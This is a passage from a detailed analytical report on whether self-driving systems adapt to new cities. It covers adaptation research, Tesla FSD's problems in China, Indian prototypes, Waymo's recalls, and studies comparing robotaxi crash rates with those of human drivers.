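which is 0.69 at 50% and 0.20 at 95%. The other signal compares where the system recently expected the car to be by now with where the car really is. After each frame, the system proposes a small change that should reduce both. It limits how far the change can move it from a running average of its recent settings. It then repeats its earlier prediction with the new settings, and keeps them only if the prediction improves. In SparseDrive this involves 7,680 of 86 million parameters and takes about 18 milliseconds per frame.

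Adaptation removed only 10% to 36% of the increase in SparseDrive's path error outside Boston, and 8% to 45% of the increase in collisions. It hardly helped in Holland Village, where the system performed worst, but it was more effective in a small set of Singapore scenes with close interactions between road users, where the collision rate fell from 1.15% to 0.29%.

Even these gains may overstate what a driverless car would achieve, because the tests used recordings of human driving. The system learned by comparing its predictions with the car's real position, which reflected what a driver in Singapore had just done. In a driverless car, the position would mostly reflect the system's own plan, so a bad plan would look like a good prediction if the car followed it accurately. Fang and colleagues also tested the method on systems that controlled a simulated car over ten routes, but they added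 heavy noise to the camera images rather than moving the car to a new city. All five systems drove better with adaptation, and one collided on four routes instead of seven.

The uncertainty signal is also poorly suited to looser rules. If a system is 98% sure that a rider will yield, but the true probability is 60%, it needs to become less certain. This method adjusts only the certainty of object detection, so it would neither worsen nor correct that error. The second signal concerns only the car's own movement, so it doesn't directly measure whether others gave way either.

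### How much local data it takes

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of how much local data helps. The method, developed at the chip company Qualcomm, keeps a library of about 7,000 recorded human driving paths, each paired with a learned description of its type of scene. In a new scene, the system finds the most similar stored descriptions and combines their paths into a prediction. If nothing in the library is very similar, it gives the prediction a high uncertainty.

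In a new city, the library's predictions can serve as substitute labels, so that a driving system can train on local footage for which nobody has prepared the correct paths. The library's uncertainty can also help identify the local samples most worth labelling. The table shows SparseDrive's average path error in Singapore after training in Boston and then retraining on different amounts of Singapore data. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,435 Singapore training samples in the same dataset, and the approximate numbers in the first column are based on that total.

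| Labelled local samples | Ordinary retraining, random samples | RoCA, most uncertain samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 m | 0.791 m |
| 5% (about 620) | 0.891 m | 0.673 m |
| 10% (about 1,240) | 0.839 m | 0.604 m |
| 15% (about 1,870) | 0.823 m | 0.561 m |
| All (about 12,400) | 0.544 m | 0.492 m |

With 15% of the local samples, RoCA came close to matching ordinary retraining on all of them. Its collision rate was 0.102%, compared with 0.114% for ordinary retraining on the full set and 0.174% without adaptation. With footage but no labels, RoCA reduced the path error to 0.711 metres. Ordinary retraining on random samples would need well over 15% of the labels to match that.

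The dataset has two labelled samples per second, so the full Singapore set is less than two hours of driving and 15% of it is about a quarter of an hour. RoCA reduces only the labelling, because somebody still has to drive the full distance before it can select the samples. The reported errors are also averages over mostly routine driving. A system could reduce its average error to half a metre with two hours of driving data without encountering any of the rare situations in which people are killed.

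Qian and colleagues need no labels from the new city because they make artificial pictures of it. CityGen takes a labelled scene from Singapore and keeps the outlines of its lanes and the boxes around its road users. An image generator then redraws the scene in the style of Boston, guided by a vision-language model's descriptions of unlabelled Boston footage. The lanes and road users stay in place, so the original labels still fit. The driving systems train first on these pictures and then on the real Singapore images.

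In Boston, the average detection score rose from 10.2 to 13.1, nearly half way to the 16.5 of a system trained on real images from both cities. The score for recognizing the road layout rose from 43.5 to 50.8, but training on both cities gave 76.0. The planner's path error fell from 1.045 to 0.984 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.442% to 0.350%. A generic method of varying the images, with no Boston style, reduced the collision rate to 0.353%, so imitating Boston's look probably contributed little to the drop in collisions.

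CityGen addresses almost nothing beyond covariate shift. It changes the appearance of buildings, trees and light but leaves every vehicle where it was in Singapore, on the left-hand side of the road. A planner can't learn from these artificial scenes how people in Boston behave, which may be why planning improved less than detection.

Developers still rely on data from local human driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* cites the British company Wayve, which took its system on a tour of 500 cities. According to the paper's summary, the system could drive without local training in cities similar enough to those it had learned from, but needed recordings of local driving where traffic patterns were distinctly different. The paper also cites Waymo's decision in 2025 to begin in Tokyo with human drivers at the wheel to collect data, much as it later planned to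 do in Munich. It gives no amounts of data for either company, but Wayve's experience fits the experiments in that the need for local data depends on how much a city's traffic differs from what the system was trained on.

### Adapting to looser rules

Boston and Singapore have different street plans and buildings, and their traffic drives on opposite sides of the road, but both have good maps and drivers who mostly follow the rules. So do Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, where some of these systems also drove. The experiments are therefore good evidence that systems can adapt to new layouts, but weak evidence of how they would adapt to places where people often ignore lanes and right of way.

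One result from *TerraZero* does bear on rule-breaking. Wu and colleagues tested a policy on InterPlan, a set of 80 ordinary recorded scenes that researchers had altered to include jaywalking pedestrians, accident sites, roadworks and overtaking against oncoming traffic. The policy scored 71 out of 100, the highest of the planners compared but well below its 94 on ordinary scenes. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that often froze at the German and San Francisco sites, dropped from 92 to 42. The TerraZero policy had trained with similar obstacles and jaywalkers in simulation, and Wu and colleagues credit that training for the difference.

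Self-play can thus prepare a policy for people who break the rules, if the simulator includes them. For Bangalore, a developer could add riders who take any gap and drivers who yield only 60% of the time. The policy would then learn the new p(*y*|*x*) that a lane map leaves out. But someone would have to find out whether drivers there yield 60% or 80% of the time, and whether that changes with the size of the other vehicle or the time of day. This also requires local data, although it may be cheaper to collect than recordings of expert driving. A drone over a junction, as in the Taiwanese recordings, captures hundreds of such encounters without a test car.

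Of the experiments so far, the Indian motorcycle tests come closest to adaptation under looser rules. A few hundred local clips greatly improved general models, but the models only had to identify a rider's manoeuvre. A car that acted on their answers would also have to cope with wrong answers and with riders who changed their plans in response to the car.

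## Field reports from China, India and American cities

Cars on public roads have to deal with people who react, whereas the recorded scooters in the Taiwanese tests could not swerve and the policies trained on city maps encountered mostly copies of themselves. Evidence about cars on public roads comes from regulators' files, company statements, journalists and owners with cameras. One well-documented incident proves that a system can fail in a certain way, but working out how often it does so also requires knowing how many times the system handled the same situation successfully, and companies rarely publish that number.

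### Tesla in China

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver must supervise it constantly. In February 2025 Tesla began offering a limited version for city streets in China. Fan (2025) gave the price as 64,000 yuan, about $8,800, in *Tesla prepares to deploy long-awaited self driving features in China*. Tesla planned to tell customers that the system could recognise traffic lights, make turns and change lanes.

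Tesla trains FSD on video that its cars record on the road. In *Elon Musk's dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China*, Hetzner (2025) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, telling investors why this did not work in China. The Chinese government would not let Tesla send training video out of the country, and the American government would not let Tesla train the system there, so Tesla's engineers used videos of Chinese streets that they found on the internet.

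Such videos can teach a system what Chinese buses, signs and scooters look like. They are less useful for learning how to drive there, because they usually don't record what the driver did with the wheel and pedals, and dashcams have a different view of the road than Tesla's cameras do. They should help more with covariate shift than with concept shift.

Musk named bus lanes as one of the biggest difficulties. Private cars can use them at some hours but not others, and a driver who enters one at the wrong time gets a ticket automatically. A short clip of cars driving in a bus lane may not show whether they were allowed to be there.

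Fines followed soon after the launch. Automotive World reports that the car blogger Chen Zhen received seven fines in a single drive, during which the car used bicycle lanes, crossed solid lines and went straight from turning lanes. CarScoops reports that the drive took place in Beijing and that the car mistook a bicycle lane for a right-turn lane at a junction where a police car was waiting.

Tesla also did badly in a comparison with Chinese rivals. In one test session, FSD committed 34 traffic violations and the driver had to intervene 24 times. Li Auto's L7 had 14 violations and 9 interventions, and Aito's M9 had 14 and 12. These figures come second-hand from Automotive World and CarScoops, which both cite Shine, a state-owned Shanghai news outlet. Automotive World says Shine ran the test, while CarScoops credits a Chinese car review team. Neither gives the length of the route or explains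 how the testers counted violations. CarNewsChina's *Comparison of Tesla “FSD” in China with ADAS systems* describes another drive, in which the driver of a Tesla had to take over six times, the last time because the car tried to enter a bicycle lane.

All this happened on streets with painted lanes, posted hours and automatic tickets, so it is evidence about unfamiliar rules rather than loosely enforced ones. A street where nobody enforced the bus lane would have been easier for FSD in this respect. Local knowledge seems to help, since both Chinese systems had fewer than half as many violations as Tesla's, but 14 in one session is still poor for a system on its home roads.

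A highway test a few months later had a very different outcome. In July 2025, the state broadcaster CCTV and the car platform Dongchedi put 36 models through staged hazards. Profit by Pakistan Today (2025) reports that two Tesla models passed five of the six highway scenarios, the best result, while Aito's M9 failed three. According to TechNode (2025), the Tesla was much better than the others at detecting a construction barrier and getting round broken-down vehicles. Musk pointed out that it had done this without local training data.

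So the M9 did better than Tesla's car on city rules and worse on highway hazards. The tests were small and may have used different software versions, but the reversal makes sense because a broken-down lorry requires the same response in Texas as in China, while the right response to a bus lane depends on the local traffic code. FSD's obstacle avoidance apparently carried over to China better than its handling of lane rules.

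A year after the launch, some Chinese owners were still sharing tickets for running red lights and driving in bicycle lanes, while others praised the system for driving like a human, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Few of these owners can have had the city version, because AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026) reports that the rollout soon stopped, pending regulatory approval, and left owners with limited highway functions. The delay is weak evidence about the software because Chinese regulators were withholding full approval as leverage in trade talks, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Automotive World.

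Tesla also set up a data centre in Shanghai to support FSD's introduction, and in August 2026 an insider denied rumours of its closure, according to TechNode's *Tesla insider says reports of Shanghai FSD data center shutdown are untrue* (2026). On 4 December 2026 Tesla began rolling out an upgrade that handles city junctions and roundabouts. It is still a Level 2 system, and drivers must take over at highway toll stations, according to TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026). It is too early to know whether the upgrade has stopped the bus-lane and bicycle-lane errors.

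### The same system on American roads

The Beijing fines may not mean that Chinese rules confused FSD, because it could have broken rules just as often in the United States. On 7 October 2025, the regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations there. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers about 2.88 million cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires. The incidents injured 23 people and killed nobody.

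Many of the reports concern red lights. In six of them, a Tesla using FSD ran a red light at a junction and crashed. At least some of these cars seem to have stopped completely first. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. In 22 other reports, FSD entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road, sometimes past signs that forbade it.

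Another 11 reports concern cars that went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane for through traffic. Chen's car went straight on from a turn-only lane in Beijing. FSD has encountered American lane arrows more than those of any other country, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain what happened in China.

Nor can the number of fines show which country FSD handles worse:

tickets = distance driven × violations per km × chance of a ticket for each violation

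Suppose, with invented numbers, that FSD commits one violation every 50 km in both countries, and that a violation leads to a ticket 60% of the time in Beijing but 1% of the time in an American suburb. Over 1,000 km, it would get 12 tickets in Beijing and most likely none in the suburb, although it drove equally badly in both. NHTSA's 58 incidents come from complaints, crash reports and the press, so they also leave out violations that nobody reported, and the document doesn't give the distance driven.

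Attentive drivers will also have prevented some violations, so NHTSA is examining whether FSD warns drivers of what it is about to do and gives them enough time to react. A driver who could easily correct an error in a straight lane may find it much harder to do so when the car suddenly moves into oncoming traffic.

### Prototypes in India

In China, a system has to deal with unfamiliar rules, but Indian streets combine missing infrastructure, mixed traffic and loose rule-following. The Core's *Self-Driving Cars* describes a six-minute film by Swaayatt Robots, a Bhopal company that started in 2015. In the film, a Mahindra Bolero drives itself along a dusty, crowded street without lane markings, signs or pavement. It steers around a cow and copes with pedestrians and two-wheelers that cut across its path.

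Swaayatt's methods suit such streets. Waymo depends on detailed maps, which are expensive to make for every street. Swaayatt uses sparse maps or satellite positioning instead, and has focused its research on probabilistic algorithms for motion planning and decision-making. Minus Zero, whose prototype appeared in the Bangalore film, also uses a probabilistic model and relies largely on AI. Its co-founder Gursimran Kalra criticises earlier systems for needing heavy sensors and being unable to handle unusual human behaviour. Both approaches address a weakness of the planners in Taiwan, which started from the centre line of a mapped lane.

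The films are good evidence that software can drive on an Indian street, which some people have doubted. They are much weaker evidence of how reliably it can do so. Imagine a system that needs human help once every three minutes on average, which would make it useless as a taxi. If its failures come at random, the chance of six minutes without one is

e^(−6/3) ≈ 0.14

so a developer who filmed ten drives would have a 77% chance of getting at least one clean film. Nothing suggests that Swaayatt or Minus Zero chose their films this way, but a viewer can't rule it out. A log of every drive, with its distance, its traffic and each time the person at the wheel took over, would be much better evidence.

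Minus Zero has had official permission since 2025 to drive on quiet side streets, but a film of a drive on one of them can't show how the car would handle a major junction or a fast road at night.

Both companies want to sell their technology abroad. Swaayatt's founder, Sanjeev Sharma, calls India the most complex and adverse environment imaginable for autonomous vehicles, which implies that a system that works there should work anywhere. Lukas Wuttke told Messe Frankfurt that an AI can learn more from a short stretch of Bangalore than from several kilometres of German motorway. The recognition tests only partly support this, since the network trained on Indian images also did poorly in Europe. A car that had learned to negotiate for every gap would also need to learn when other road users in Germany expect it to wait.

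In India, local developers are starting in much more orderly places. Minus Zero is working with the lorry maker Ashok Leyland on self-driving trucks for ports, factories and company sites, where routes are fixed. Flow Pilot, a driver-assistance system that runs on an Android phone and was trained on about 100,000 miles of Indian driving, works only on highways. The companies probably chose these settings as much because of demand as because of difficulty, but their first products won't test the claim about disorderly streets.

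Driver assistance is already spreading through ordinary Indian traffic, which makes it easier to study than prototypes. In *Adapting ADAS to Indian Driving and User Needs*, Sankpal, Magar and colleagues (2026) recorded everyday driving on Indian roads to compare how drivers and Level 2 features handle situations such as unclear lanes, unpredictable pedestrians and encroachments on the road. The features include forward-collision warning, adaptive cruise control and blind-spot detection. The study's premise is that their designers often assumed structured Western traffic, whereas Indian drivers constantly negotiate.

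Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead, so scooters can keep filling it, as they would with a car that followed RSS. The driver may then switch the feature off, which removes its protection. A study of this kind can reveal such mismatches, but showing whether they make driving more dangerous would require crash or conflict data.

### What the Indian government allows

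India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, has said more than once that the country will not allow driverless cars because they would put drivers out of work. Minus Zero's founder, Gagandeep Reehal, does not expect self-driving cars in India within ten years, because hiring a driver costs much less than buying an autonomous vehicle. The absence of robotaxis from Indian streets is therefore not evidence that the technology would fail there.

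The Indian government is more supportive of driver assistance. In June 2026 it stopped requiring licences for the radio frequencies that car radar uses (77 to 81 GHz) and for the 5.9 GHz band, which vehicles can use to exchange warnings with each other and roadside equipment. Autocar India's *India clears path for self-driving and vehicle safety technology* explains that manufacturers can now sell the same hardware in India as in Europe and the United States. The government hopes this will reduce road deaths, which exceeded 177,000 in 2024.

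Despite the headline, the change doesn't authorise driverless cars or require anyone to fit the equipment. Radar can help a car brake for a scooter in the dark or in dust, but it can't detect whether the rider intends to yield. Radio warnings are useful only if the other road user has a transmitter, which a cow or a pedestrian won't have.

The closest thing to a commercial test in looser traffic may be in China. Baidu began carrying passengers in driverless cars in Wuhan in 2022, on streets shared with many scooters. But Wuhan also has lane markings, traffic lights and enforcement cameras, so its traffic is mixed but more structured than on the Bangalore side street.

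### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Temporary traffic-light failures in American cities can serve as useful natural experiments. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off as many as 130,000 customers and put out the traffic lights at major junctions. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's robotaxis stopped mid-ride across the city, and that videos showed several in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

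Waymo (2025) says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and drivers take turns. The cars sometimes also request confirmation from staff that they have made the safest choice. By Waymo's count, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that staff fell behind, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

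Even a small overload causes long delays. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait six minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. On an ordinary day, cars need help for largely unrelated reasons, so a small team can handle the requests, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at the same time.

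Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It later updated the software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reports that the company promised to handle such failures better.

This is probably the best field evidence of what happens when signals fail on otherwise orderly streets. The 7,000 crossings suggest that a robotaxi can usually get through a junction without working signals, at least in a city where drivers know the four-way-stop convention and police officers direct traffic at some junctions. However, Waymo's account doesn't include the number of cars that stalled, so the crossings don't give a success rate. In a city where the lights rarely work, or where people don't take turns, cars might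 send requests for help this often every day. The operator would then need far more staff, or software that sent fewer requests.

### School buses, floods and roadworks

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis at least five times over situations that ordinary drivers occasionally encounter. In the United States, a recall can be a software update that the owner never notices.

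| Problem | Report or recall | Vehicles covered | Events counted | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update |
| Entering floods on faster roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Entering freeway roadworks | July 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Software update |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving for now |
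| Moving off against a police officer's signal | November 2026 | 4,488 | – | Software update |

The number of vehicles includes every vehicle that ran the affected software, whether or not it drove incorrectly. The counts in the next column are incomplete because they include only the events in the recall documents and in press reports about them.

When a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, drivers must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars usually slowed or stopped, but some then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature that made them avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The system then began to classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking another road user, so the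 car moved to clear the path.

Waymo's school bus violations arose because two sensible aims conflicted and an update to motion prediction changed which one took priority. No missing sign or disobedient driver was involved. Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025 and reported no collisions. A year later, NHTSA began to investigate whether the correction had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

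On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio during severe weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent remedy.

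That response was quick and sensible, but it shrank the operational design domain without improving the driving. Later crash rates will also be weak evidence of how the cars handle floods if the cars are kept off the road in storms.

Roadworks caused the most persistent trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in Phoenix in April 2026 when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. One passenger told local television that his car had accelerated to 70 mph in the construction lane and that nobody answered his call for help, according to The Washington Times (2026).

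The incidents in all 13 entries happened on only three days, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, most of the drivers behind will probably read it correctly, but copies of the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, as Teslas apparently did at the junction in Joppa. The 13 entries may therefore represent only a few layouts that the software could not interpret. They also don't include the number of freeway roadworks that the cars passed safely, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

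Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips. There were 11 more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The update had not solved the problem, although it may have made it rarer. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways starting 11 November. The state's motor vehicle department called their repeated entry into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

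Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit near the latest construction site, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company also suspended freeway driving in other states while it reviewed the cars' performance. The absence of collisions is reassuring, but it partly depended on where the workers happened to be standing. These incidents hardly affect Waymo's overall crash rate, which is separate evidence.

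Cones temporarily close a lane that is still on the map and may still have its painted lines. In simulated tests, Gerstenecker and colleagues found similar weaknesses in trained systems when they moved or removed cones and signs at roadworks. The freeway incidents show that a commercial system with long experience of real roads can have the same kind of trouble, though the cause may be different.

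### When a police officer replaces the rules

California also cited an incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass a highway patrol car during a "traffic break", when an officer weaves slowly across all the lanes with lights on to hold traffic back. The Waymo briefly drove onto the hard shoulder until the police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the patrol car because the officer plainly did not want to be passed. He argues that driving is a social behaviour as well as a matter of rules and infrastructure.

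The recall over hand signals concerns cars that stopped when an officer directing traffic at a junction told them to, but might not stay stopped. This resembles the school-bus problem and some of the Tesla incidents at red lights. In each case, the car was right to stop but then moved before it had permission. Waiting is difficult to automate because a car that waits too long blocks the street, as many did during the power cut. The right time to move depends on what another person does, which may take five seconds or five minutes.

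In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman use such incidents to argue that crash rates are too narrow a measure of safety. They also suggest a way to handle situations that no developer foresaw. The car must detect that it cannot cope before it gets into serious trouble, move somewhere temporarily safe and call for help. The people who answer must then understand the situation and have enough control to resolve it.

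In the American incidents, the cars failed at different points in that sequence. During the power cut, they requested help, but it came too slowly. In San Antonio, the car detected the danger and drove on anyway. At the school buses, the software misinterpreted the scene with no sign of uncertainty, so there was nothing obvious to trigger a request for help. This last kind of failure is the most worrying for unstructured roads, because a system that confidently but wrongly predicts that a rider will yield won't request help.

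Hogan also asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. This seldom happens in California, but at a jammed junction in an Indian city, a shopkeeper or bus conductor may step into the road to direct traffic. A car that waited for somebody in uniform might be stuck there for a long time.

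## Crash records compared with human drivers

A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus has plainly failed, but human drivers pass school buses too, and they also cause many crashes that a robotaxi might avoid. To find out which does more harm overall, researchers compare crash rates:

reduction = 1 − (robotaxi crashes ÷ robotaxi miles) / (human crashes ÷ human miles)

The arithmetic is easy. The hard part is finding four numbers that belong together.

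### How researchers build the comparison

Robotaxi companies report their own crashes. Since 2021, an NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order has required them to report a crash if the automation was driving at any point within 30 seconds of it. Until June 2025, almost any physical contact counted as a crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), mentions, for example, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

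Data on human crashes come from police records. Drivers usually have to report only crashes that cause injury or more than about $1,000 in damage, and many don't report even those. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the unreported share at around half. A comparison of raw counts would therefore include nearly every robotaxi scrape but only about half of human crashes.

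One way to reduce the effect of unreported crashes is to count only the more serious ones, which are more likely to be reported. Waymo uses three main measures: crashes that injure anyone, crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and crashes in which the police report records a serious injury or death. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone inside or outside the robotaxi, regardless of who was at fault. But serious crashes are rare, so even a large fleet has few to count.

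Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes, which it makes to the first of these measures, works as follows:

corrected human rate = police-reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

Waymo's crash rate is 82% lower than the human benchmark with the correction and would still be 74% lower without it. Waymo's rate is 0.67 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the benchmark is 3.77 with the correction and about 2.56 without it. Waymo applies no correction to the other two measures, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

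Waymo's weighting by area helps match the roads, but the company can't match the time of day because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night than during the day. Quartz (2026) overstates how close the match is when it describes the comparison as one with people driving identical routes.

The comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. Police records also leave out vehicles that made no contact, so the rule treats Waymo and human drivers equally. It counts a crash in which a driver hits a stopped robotaxi, but not one in which a driver swerves around the robotaxi and hits somebody else. Because robotaxis are known for stopping in odd places, the rule may leave out a larger share of the harm they cause than of the harm human drivers cause.

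### Waymo's own results

The earliest comparison of this kind covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A larger peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles up to the end of January 2025. Co-author Trent Victor is Waymo's director of safety research.

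The autonomous vehicles had significantly lower rates of injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries than human drivers. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes that set off an airbag were 91% lower (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

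The mileage has since grown almost fivefold. Quartz reported in July 2026 that Waymo had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million miles driven through March. In September, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gave the 95% figure from Waymo's next update, which covered 271.3 million miles through the end of June.

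The 94% and 95% figures for serious crashes both depend on very few crashes. Waymo had 55 fewer serious crashes than its benchmark predicts, which works out to 3 instead of about 58. If the benchmark is exactly right and serious crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99% fewer. One more serious crash would have lowered the reduction from 95% to 93%, so the rise from 94% to 95% is not evidence that the cars improved. The injury figure is more certain because it comes from about 182 crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 1,020. The same calculation gives a confidence interval of 79% to 85% fewer.

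The next table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
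| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and the reduction is smallest for this type. A car has much less control over being hit by other vehicles than over hitting them.

The reduction also varies by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco. Most of this variation comes from the human benchmark, which varies much more than Waymo's own rate of 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles across the five areas. How much safer Waymo looks in a city therefore depends mostly on how dangerous human driving is there, or on how well the benchmark measures it.

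In June 2025, Waymo refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (2025). The results for minor crashes can still be downloaded, but they are less favorable to the company, as the 55% in the first study suggests. An outside estimate that includes milder crashes is a useful check.

### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues published an analysis of federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all operators of Level 4 vehicles. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded about a quarter of these because a person was driving, the car was on private property or no real crash took place, which left 736.

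The three researchers removed minor crashes from the robotaxi count instead of adding estimated unreported crashes to the human count. For each incident, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on it. At least two of the three had to agree on each classification. They judged that 22% of the crashes were definitely or possibly serious enough for a call to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

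Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, and police recorded 901,525 crash involvements among them.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
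| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81% (68% to 89%). The combined human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive most. Weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage instead would lower the overall reduction only to 67%.

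Austin differed because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two. One crash would have put its rate 48% below the human rate, and three would have put it 55% above. In its later record there, which covers 21 million miles, Waymo had 84% fewer injury crashes than its own benchmark.

The modest result for San Francisco probably has a different cause. The human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate in the area at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap, and most of the rest presumably comes from differences in the streets covered. Waymo's benchmark should be more accurate, but it also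 makes the comparison more favourable to Waymo. Even with the lower human rate, corrected in the same way, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be about 64% below that of human drivers.

The study's weakest point is its judgement about which crashes a person would report, because the result depends heavily on it. The 736 incidents include 372 from Waymo's driverless cars, and counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, almost twice the human rate. The researchers excluded 308 of these as too minor. They would have to be wrong about roughly 139 of those for Waymo's rate to equal the human rate, which seems unlikely. They also included all the doubtful cases. If they had counted only the clear ones, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

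The gap between Waymo and human drivers looks even larger when fault is considered. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice in 50 million miles, 91% less often than human drivers do. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, which is 40% below the rate for human-driven cars, though the confidence interval just includes no difference.

Only crashes with cyclists showed no improvement, at 1.19 times the human rate, but there were just three, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo later reported 9 cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65, which makes a real disadvantage unlikely.

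### Insurance claims

Insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone calls the police. A liability claim is a demand for compensation from the party alleged to have caused the damage, so counting these claims also partly filters out crashes that were someone else's fault. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, and Waymo together studied Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

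*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance.

The second comparison addresses the reasonable suspicion that Waymo's advantage comes largely from its new, well-equipped cars. The two sets of percentages imply that drivers of recent cars had only around 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers in general, so better vehicles account for little of the difference.

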